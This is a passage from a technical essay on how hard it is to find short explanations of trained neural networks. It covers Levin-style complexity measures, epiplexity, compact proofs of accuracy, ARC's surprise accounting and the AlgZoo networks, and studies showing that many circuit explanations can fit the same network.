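The conditional form Kt(π | M) gives the program access to the model. Suppose π has 1,000 bits and the checker needs about 1,000 steps, or 2^10, for each candidate. The 500-bit search program may have to try about 2^1001 strings, so it runs for up to 2^1011 steps and scores about 500 + 1,011 = 1,511. The program "print π" scores 1,030, with 1,000 bits for π, 20 for the instruction and 10 for the running time. So the brute-force program no longer gives π a low score.

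Now suppose a cleverer method, a 600-bit program, computes π from the weights in 2^50 steps, which takes 13 days at a billion steps per second. Its score is 650, so Kt(π | M) is at most 650. Kt is therefore low only if some program is both short and reasonably fast.

Kt also corresponds to a procedure called universal search, which Levin described in 1973. It runs all programs side by side and gives each program p a fraction 2^(−|p|) of the total time, so a 10-bit program gets about a thousandth. It checks their outputs and stops at the first correct answer. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives a version for an ordinary computer that works in rounds and doubles the total time in each one. The guide *Algorithmic Information Theory* explains that Kt(x) is the logarithm of the time universal search takes to produce x, excluding the time spent checking.

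Universal search is as fast as the best possible method up to a constant factor, which doesn't grow with the size of the model but is enormous. The 600-bit program gets a fraction 2^(−600) of the running time, which makes the factor 2^600. Universal search therefore needs about 2^650 steps, or 5 × 10^195, to find what that program finds in 13 days.

A low Kt score doesn't mean the search is feasible, because Kt adds only the logarithm of the running time. A 100-bit program that runs for 2^100 steps scores only 200, but at a billion steps per second it would take 40 trillion years. Kt also counts the 600 bits of the clever method but not how hard the method is to invent. Universal search includes that difficulty, but it tries programs blindly, so it is a poor model of researchers who have some idea of what to look for.

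Universal search also needs a fast way to check candidate explanations, an assumption that *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) states explicitly. For the network built from an unsatisfiable formula, a very short program prints the right explanation, "it always outputs 0", almost immediately, so the explanation's Kt is tiny. But universal search may be unable to confirm this explanation in a reasonable time, so the search may continue even after finding it.

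### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure for someone who has limited computing power and sees only data. They consider programs P that assign a probability to every possible dataset and that can compute these probabilities, and draw samples, within T steps. Let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where X is the random data and E is the average over it. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, written S_T(X), and the remaining term is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity is the structure that a fast program can exploit, and the entropy is whatever still looks random to it.

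Suppose X has 10,000 bits and comes from a simple simulation. A 50-bit program that treats every bit as a coin flip leaves 10,000 bits unexplained, for a total of 10,050. A 2,000-bit program that encodes recurring patterns leaves 3,000, for a total of 5,000. A 300-bit program that repeats the simulation exactly leaves none, but it needs more than T steps. Of the two programs that run within the limit, the one that encodes patterns has the smaller total, so the epiplexity is 2,000 bits and the entropy is 3,000. If we raise the limit enough to run the simulation, the epiplexity falls to 300 and the entropy to 0. The Game of Life works like this for someone who lacks the compute to simulate the whole grid and has to learn about gliders instead.

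The measure treats pseudorandom data very differently than Kolmogorov complexity does. For example, a generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The generator and seed together are a short description of the output that also runs fast, so even K^t is only a little over 256 bits. But to give such outputs a high probability, P would have to distinguish them from random strings, which no efficient program can do if the generator is secure. Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial time limits, the entropy is almost a million bits and the epiplexity is close to a constant. To someone without the seed, the output would likewise look like a million bits of noise.

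But the definition of epiplexity uses P*, the best program within the time limit, no matter how hard it would be to find. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that searching over all programs is intractable, so in practice they train neural networks and estimate the length of the result. Their simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss, which is close to the excess description length. They warn that this isn't rigorous, because the difference between two upper bounds needn't be an upper bound. A stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. It produces an explicit code for the student but takes 2 to 10 times as long.

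An experiment with elementary cellular automata shows how much the estimate depends on the search. These automata are rows of cells that update according to a table of 8 bits, called a rule. Language models were given a starting row of 64 cells and trained to predict the row after 48 updates. They soon predicted rule 15 perfectly. On rule 54 they improved slowly and learned a lot of structure. On rule 30 they learned nothing, so the estimate gave maximal entropy and no epiplexity.

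A short program can predict rule 30's outputs exactly by looking up 48 × 64 = 3,072 cells in the table, far less work than one pass through a language model. Finzi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the outputs are intractable to predict with limited computation. By the formal definition, the entropy should be close to zero if the time limit allows those lookups. Either the models could not represent 48 successive updates, or training failed to find the right weights. Finzi and colleagues mention in a footnote that the definition could be restricted to models that a given optimiser can reach with a given architecture. The measure would then reflect the search, but its value would change with every improvement in training.

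### Planting descriptions of known length

Compiling rule 30 into a transformer, as Shaw and colleagues did with parity, would help distinguish these two possibilities. The same approach could measure more generally how much computation it takes to find a short description. Researchers would write programs of different lengths, say from 100 to 1,000 bits in a fixed code, and compile each into a network. They would then run several search methods with limits from, say, 10^15 to 10^21 operations, and plot the length of the shortest description each method finds at a fixed accuracy. Finzi and colleagues already plot description length against computation for their datasets, but without a planted solution there is no known length to compare the curve with.

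How the required computation grows with description length would be more informative than any single result. Suppose a method needs 10^16 operations to recover a planted description of 100 bits. If it needs four times as many for 200 bits, the number of operations grows roughly with the square of the length, and 1,000 bits would take about 10^18. If each additional bit doubles the number of operations, the method is doing little better than brute force, and 200 bits would take about 10^46. If the curve falls below the planted length, the planted description wasn't the shortest, as happened with the 967-bit network.

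The starting point of the search also matters. Abudy and colleagues started from a known solution, while Shaw and colleagues compared starting from a known solution with starting from random weights. Adding increasing amounts of noise to the compiled weights would show how close to the solution a search has to start.

The searcher should also get the network itself and not only labelled examples, as someone explaining a model would. But compiled weights are so regular that a search method might simply recognise the compiler's style. Researchers could instead train an ordinary network to imitate the compiled one, but it might compute the same outputs in another way. The planted program would then describe the network's outputs but might not describe how the network computes them.

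Two control networks would help interpret a flat curve. One would store random labels, which almost certainly have no short description. The other would compute pseudorandom labels from a 128-bit key, so it would have a short description, but nobody is expected to find it unless the key is visible in the weights. If the key is well hidden, both curves should stay near the number of bits in the labels at every feasible compute budget. A flat curve for an ordinary trained network could therefore mean either that no short description exists or that one exists but is too hard to find.

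## What attempts to explain very small trained networks have found

A network with 432 weights can be described in 13,824 bits by writing each weight as a 32-bit number. The weights fit on a few sheets of paper, and a laptop can run the network many thousands of times a second. This network therefore has a short description, whereas a larger network that a search fails to compress may or may not have one. But a list of weights doesn't show why the network gets the right answer or how often it fails, and finding that out has proved surprisingly difficult even at this size.

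Researchers usually train such networks on tasks with a known right answer, such as picking the largest of four numbers. The task then has a one-line description from the start, but researchers still have to connect that description to the weights.

### Proofs of accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has 8,320 weights, and on average they get 99.92% of inputs right. The explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies whatever it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, then 40 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 39, and the network outputs 40.

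To test this explanation, Gross and colleagues turned it into a proof. They wrote a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number b, and they proved that for any weights, b is no higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

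One such program ignores the weights and returns 0, so its proof is very short but useless. Another runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs and returns the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, including this brute-force one, and compared how much computation each needed with the accuracy it guaranteed.

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
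|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without one trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 9, 40, 12. If the network outputs 40 when the first two numbers are both 5, both 9 or both 40, it must also output 40 when they are 5 and 9. So the program only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

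The trick in the fourth row shows how knowledge of the network tightens a bound. Suppose two parts of the network contribute −10y and 10y to a score, where y is between 0 and 1. They always cancel, but a program that takes the worst case of each separately gets −10 for the first and 0 for the second, so its lower bound on their sum is −10. Someone who knows that the second part depends almost entirely on y can move its average into the first part before taking the worst case. This adds almost no computation and doubles the guaranteed accuracy.

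The last column counts the numbers someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, given the structure the proof assumes. Brute force leaves 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each input. The most compact proofs leave 2¹² to 2¹³, about as many as the network has weights. So the explanation is hardly shorter than the list of weights, but it greatly reduces the computation needed to check the network's accuracy.

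Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees, mainly because they have to allow for small errors adding up. If a simplified account of a network ignores 100 effects of up to 0.1 each, and their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to 1 or less. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it shows that the effects can't all have the same sign. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the attention matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became trivial. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

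ARC, which funded this work, concluded that provable guarantees will not scale to large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes assuming instead that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) applied this approach to the same kind of network. He approximated the errors instead of bounding them, which means his estimates can be wrong, but according to ARC they came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

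At this size the proofs save no work in practice, because a modern GPU can do 2⁴⁷ operations in seconds, while designing the strategies took a team of eight. They are useful for testing explanations that researchers have found by other methods, which is how *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs. They therefore address the difficulty of checking an explanation, but people still have to find one.

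### Permutations and modular addition

Such a test is most useful when researchers disagree, as they have about how some networks combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, and there are 120. Several groups have studied networks that take two of these permutations and output the result of applying one after the other. In 2023 one group argued that the networks multiply matrices that represent the permutations. A second group studied the same networks and argued that they sort permutations into families called cosets.

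Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. If four objects sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every reordering of them is a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. The same is true of five objects at evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each hidden unit in the network corresponds to a pair of these five points, so a complete set takes at least 25 units.

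With a complete set, the score of a possible answer depends only on how it differs from the correct answer. So if the network gives the correct answer for one pair of permutations, it does so for all 14,400. The checking program builds an idealised network with exactly this structure, tests it with a single run, and bounds how far the real network deviates from it.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Their program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of those had an incomplete set of pairs or departed from the pattern in some other way, so the failed proofs had exposed a real gap in the explanation.

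A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and that a better translation might have given a better bound. Earlier researchers had supported the coset explanation by altering parts of a network and watching its output, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that explanation can't be right.

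Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network that adds numbers modulo a prime in 2023, and it became a standard example of a network that people understand. But their account treated the layer of ReLU units as a black box. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained that layer in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), for a variant that adds modulo 59.

Each of its 512 units responds to a wave in a + b with its own phase φ, and passes on a wave with almost exactly twice that phase. The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the units is therefore like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, and the total approximates an integral:

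∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59, which is the correct answer. The network does this for a handful of frequencies k. With this formula, Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's output in time proportional to the number of weights in the layer, without running all 3,481 input pairs. They found the same pattern in another 150 networks.

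The formula fits on one line, and anyone who knows some calculus can check it. It did not appear until December 2024, although many people had studied these networks since 2023. This is a clear example of a short explanation that took much longer to find than to check, but people did the searching, and nobody recorded how much work it took.

### Surprise accounting

A guaranteed accuracy and a proof length are in different units, so it's unclear how much of one is worth how much of the other. ARC's surprise accounting puts both in bits. It asks how surprising a network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

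total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The first term counts the checks that happened to come out right. Finding that a weight is positive when it could as easily have been negative adds one bit, while a step that follows by deduction alone adds nothing. The second term measures how improbable the behaviour is once the explanation is known.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which takes one bit to state. An OR of two random values is TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106 bits, and the total of explanation and surprise falls to 107. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other. Confirming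 this takes 15 bits for the positions of the NOT gates and 7 for the other gates. "X or not X" is always TRUE, so no surprise remains and the total is 1 + 15 + 7 = 23 bits.

This resembles a two-part code, but ARC compares the total with the number of bits of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If training effectively chose one network out of 2⁴⁰, an explanation with 40 bits of surprise accounts for all of that selection, and there's no reason to expect a better one. ARC calls this a full understanding.

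### A network with ten weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in early 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. Each has a few hidden units that update after each number. The smallest one ARC analyses has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to output the position of the smaller one.

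ARC wrote a perfect version by hand. After the first number, its hidden units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. For the list 3, 5, the final hidden units are 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks the first position.

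The trained network has the same pattern of signs but less tidy weights. The difference between its two scores has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive but take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four of these regions, the network is always right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one, and it is. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the network is reliable only if the coefficients are nearly equal. They agree to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

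The error rate follows from this by geometry. In each of those two regions, the network changes its answer along a line whose slope is off by about 2⁻¹¹. Near 45 degrees, that puts the line about 2⁻¹² radians from where it should be, so the two regions together give wrong answers over an angle of about 2⁻¹¹ radians. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution, which makes every direction equally likely, so the error rate is about 2⁻¹¹/(2π), or 1 in 13,000. This estimate is very close to the measured rate and takes only a handful of operations, while measuring the rate would take tens of thousands of runs.

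The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy regions;
- 22 bits for the near-equality in the other two, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits, with no surprise remaining because the calculation is essentially exact. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of selection in training. The argument is a little circular, since the main evidence for that much selection is that the coefficients came out nearly equal. Still, 40 bits is far less than the 320 needed to store the weights.

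### Why the method stops working

This analysis can check each region separately because there are only six. Every ReLU unit is either on or off at every step, and each combination that can occur gives a region with its own coefficients. The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units and takes ten numbers as input, so there are 160 on-or-off choices and up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most of them probably never occur, but the number that do grows exponentially with depth. If each region adds just one bit of surprise, an explanation covering more than 13,824 regions has more surprise than the 13,824 bits of the weights, so it can't be a full understanding. Checking so many regions would also be slower than sampling.

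ARC next studied a network with 32 weights and four hidden units, which takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Many of its regions are approximate mirror images of one another, so one check can cover several regions. Estimates based on these symmetries are about as efficient as sampling. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, but it is less confident than it was about the first. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is 99.99% accurate.

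ARC looked for units with a recognisable function in the 432-weight network, which is right 95.3% of the time. The sum of units 2 and 4 is always the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 is set to the previous step's sum, and unit 4 to the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or 0 if it doesn't. For the list 3, 1, 5, unit 2 goes through 0, 3, 3 and unit 4 through 3, 0, 2, which gives sums of 3, 3, 5. Three more units use this running maximum to compute similar quantities, some of which leave out one of the recent numbers.

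ARC extended the idea and built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But this network has 22 hidden units, while the trained network has 16, most of which don't correspond to any unit in the handmade one. Most of the other 11 trained units are more densely connected, and small errors in the approximate descriptions build up. So ARC found a good explanation of how a network could do the task, but only a partial explanation of how the trained network does it.

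ARC asks for a method that deduces this network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as random runs estimate it with the same amount of computation. A single run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 1,000 runs take about three million, a trivial amount for a laptop. With 1,000 random runs, the typical error in the estimated accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points. To rule out lucky guesses, the method must also work on average when someone adds noise to the weights. When it released the network, ARC had no such method and said that finding one would be a major research breakthrough.

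### What has happened since

Soon after ARC's post appeared, readers began analyzing the network. One found that the activity of four units closely follows a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest one came (R² = 0.992 overall). But the reader had not looked at most of the other units and didn't know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

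Martin Keane went further, describing the hidden state as moving along a spiral, so that its angle encodes how long ago a number arrived, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest or second-largest number came first.

Someone then asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy, deduced from the weights and not from observed correlations. He worked out which units are on at each step, which let him replace the rest of the computation with a single matrix for each pair of positions. A few directions accounted for most of the variation in its output. But he wasn't sure he had "exactly followed the brief". His account describes the network's typical behaviour well, which would satisfy many interpretability researchers, but it isn't the accuracy estimate that ARC asked for. When he set every input except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose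 to 100%. Its errors therefore come from the other eight inputs, which his simplified picture leaves out, and this suggests why estimating the accuracy is a separate problem.

ARC has mostly worked on other cases. It reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling for estimating averages of random products. In 2026 it launched a contest with the platform AIcrowd, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for networks with random weights, not the trained ones in AlgZoo. According to Team Puffi, one of the entrants, contestants in the first phase had to estimate the average activations of a network with 32 layers of 256 units. The compute budget is enough for roughly 65,000 ordinary runs.

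Some entries did much better than plain sampling, largely by sampling more cleverly. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference, using the same fixed set of carefully spaced inputs for every network. This exploits the shape of the input distribution and requires no knowledge of the particular weights. Team Puffi relied partly on deduction from the network's structure, calculating averages from the weights for the first nine layers and then using them to correct the sampling error in the rest.

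One contestant disclosed that the AI agents Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had contributed to the ideas, experiments and writing. Nobody appears to have published a serious attempt by AI agents to explain the 432-weight network, or any method that matches sampling on it. Christiano calls explaining the AlgZoo networks a milestone still to come. He presumably means explaining them with a general algorithm, since ARC already claims to understand the smallest ones by hand.

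### Many explanations that fit equally well

All these were attempts to find a single explanation of a network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether there is only one by listing every candidate in networks small enough to allow it. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible circuit in it on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly.

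For each circuit, they also listed the ways to label its units as logic gates that are consistent with the units' activations. There were 536 on average, or 45,543 explanations in total. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR:

- "A or B, and not both";
- "A and not B, or B and not A".

Researchers looked for units that behave like each formula's intermediate steps, even when activations from one run are copied into another. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. By this test, the network implements both algorithms.

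As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the larger circuits. None of the networks had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

Some of this may be because XOR is so simple. With four possible inputs, a hidden layer has only about four distinct states apart from noise, and many labels fit four states. Méloux and colleagues therefore also looked at a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. These are not necessarily different algorithms, since many of the circuits may be other circuits plus a few unnecessary connections.

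Once a code is fixed, the shortest explanation still has a definite length, but several explanations may share that length. A slightly different code, in which a connection takes more bits to describe than a unit, could also make a different explanation the shortest. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Singling out one of 45,543 candidates takes about 15.5 bits of information, none of which comes from the network's behaviour on the task.

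How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. ARC would accept any explanation that gives an accurate estimate. But for someone who wants to know which mechanism a network really uses, these counts show how serious the redundancy that Adolfi and colleagues described can be. Stricter tests can help. For the permutation networks, a proof of accuracy distinguished two accounts that interventions could not.

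### Hard to find, or hardly looked for

ARC says the field has put too little work into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. Past results give this view some support. Volunteers working in their spare time found structure in the 432-weight network, and researchers explained the permutation and addition networks, which attracted more attention, step by step over a couple of years. If ARC is right, the 432-weight network is unexplained mainly because few people have tried to explain it.

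But lack of effort doesn't explain everything. ARC's post credits at least six researchers and visitors, who had spent longer on this family of networks than on any other in the collection, and they succeeded with 32 weights but not with 432. Each success so far has also needed an insight specific to the task, such as the symmetries of a tetrahedron or a trigonometric integral. Those insights came from people who knew the relevant mathematics, and there's no sign yet of a procedure for producing more. It is also possible that no estimate can match sampling on this network, since the weights guarantee a short description but not one that helps predict the accuracy with little computation.

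The evidence seems to show that current methods scale badly, but not that every method must. A claim of hardness needs at least a trend, and so far only three networks have been studied, with no record of the hours spent on each. This gap would be easy to fill. A network of the same kind with 8 hidden units that reads five numbers has 112 weights, and one with 12 units that reads eight has 252. Several teams, or AI agents with a fixed compute budget, could each start with only the weights and record how much work it takes to match sampling. If the work grows in proportion to the number of weights, too little effort is the better explanation for the failure on the 432-weight network. If the work multiplies with each small increase in size, more effort of the same kind won't be enough.
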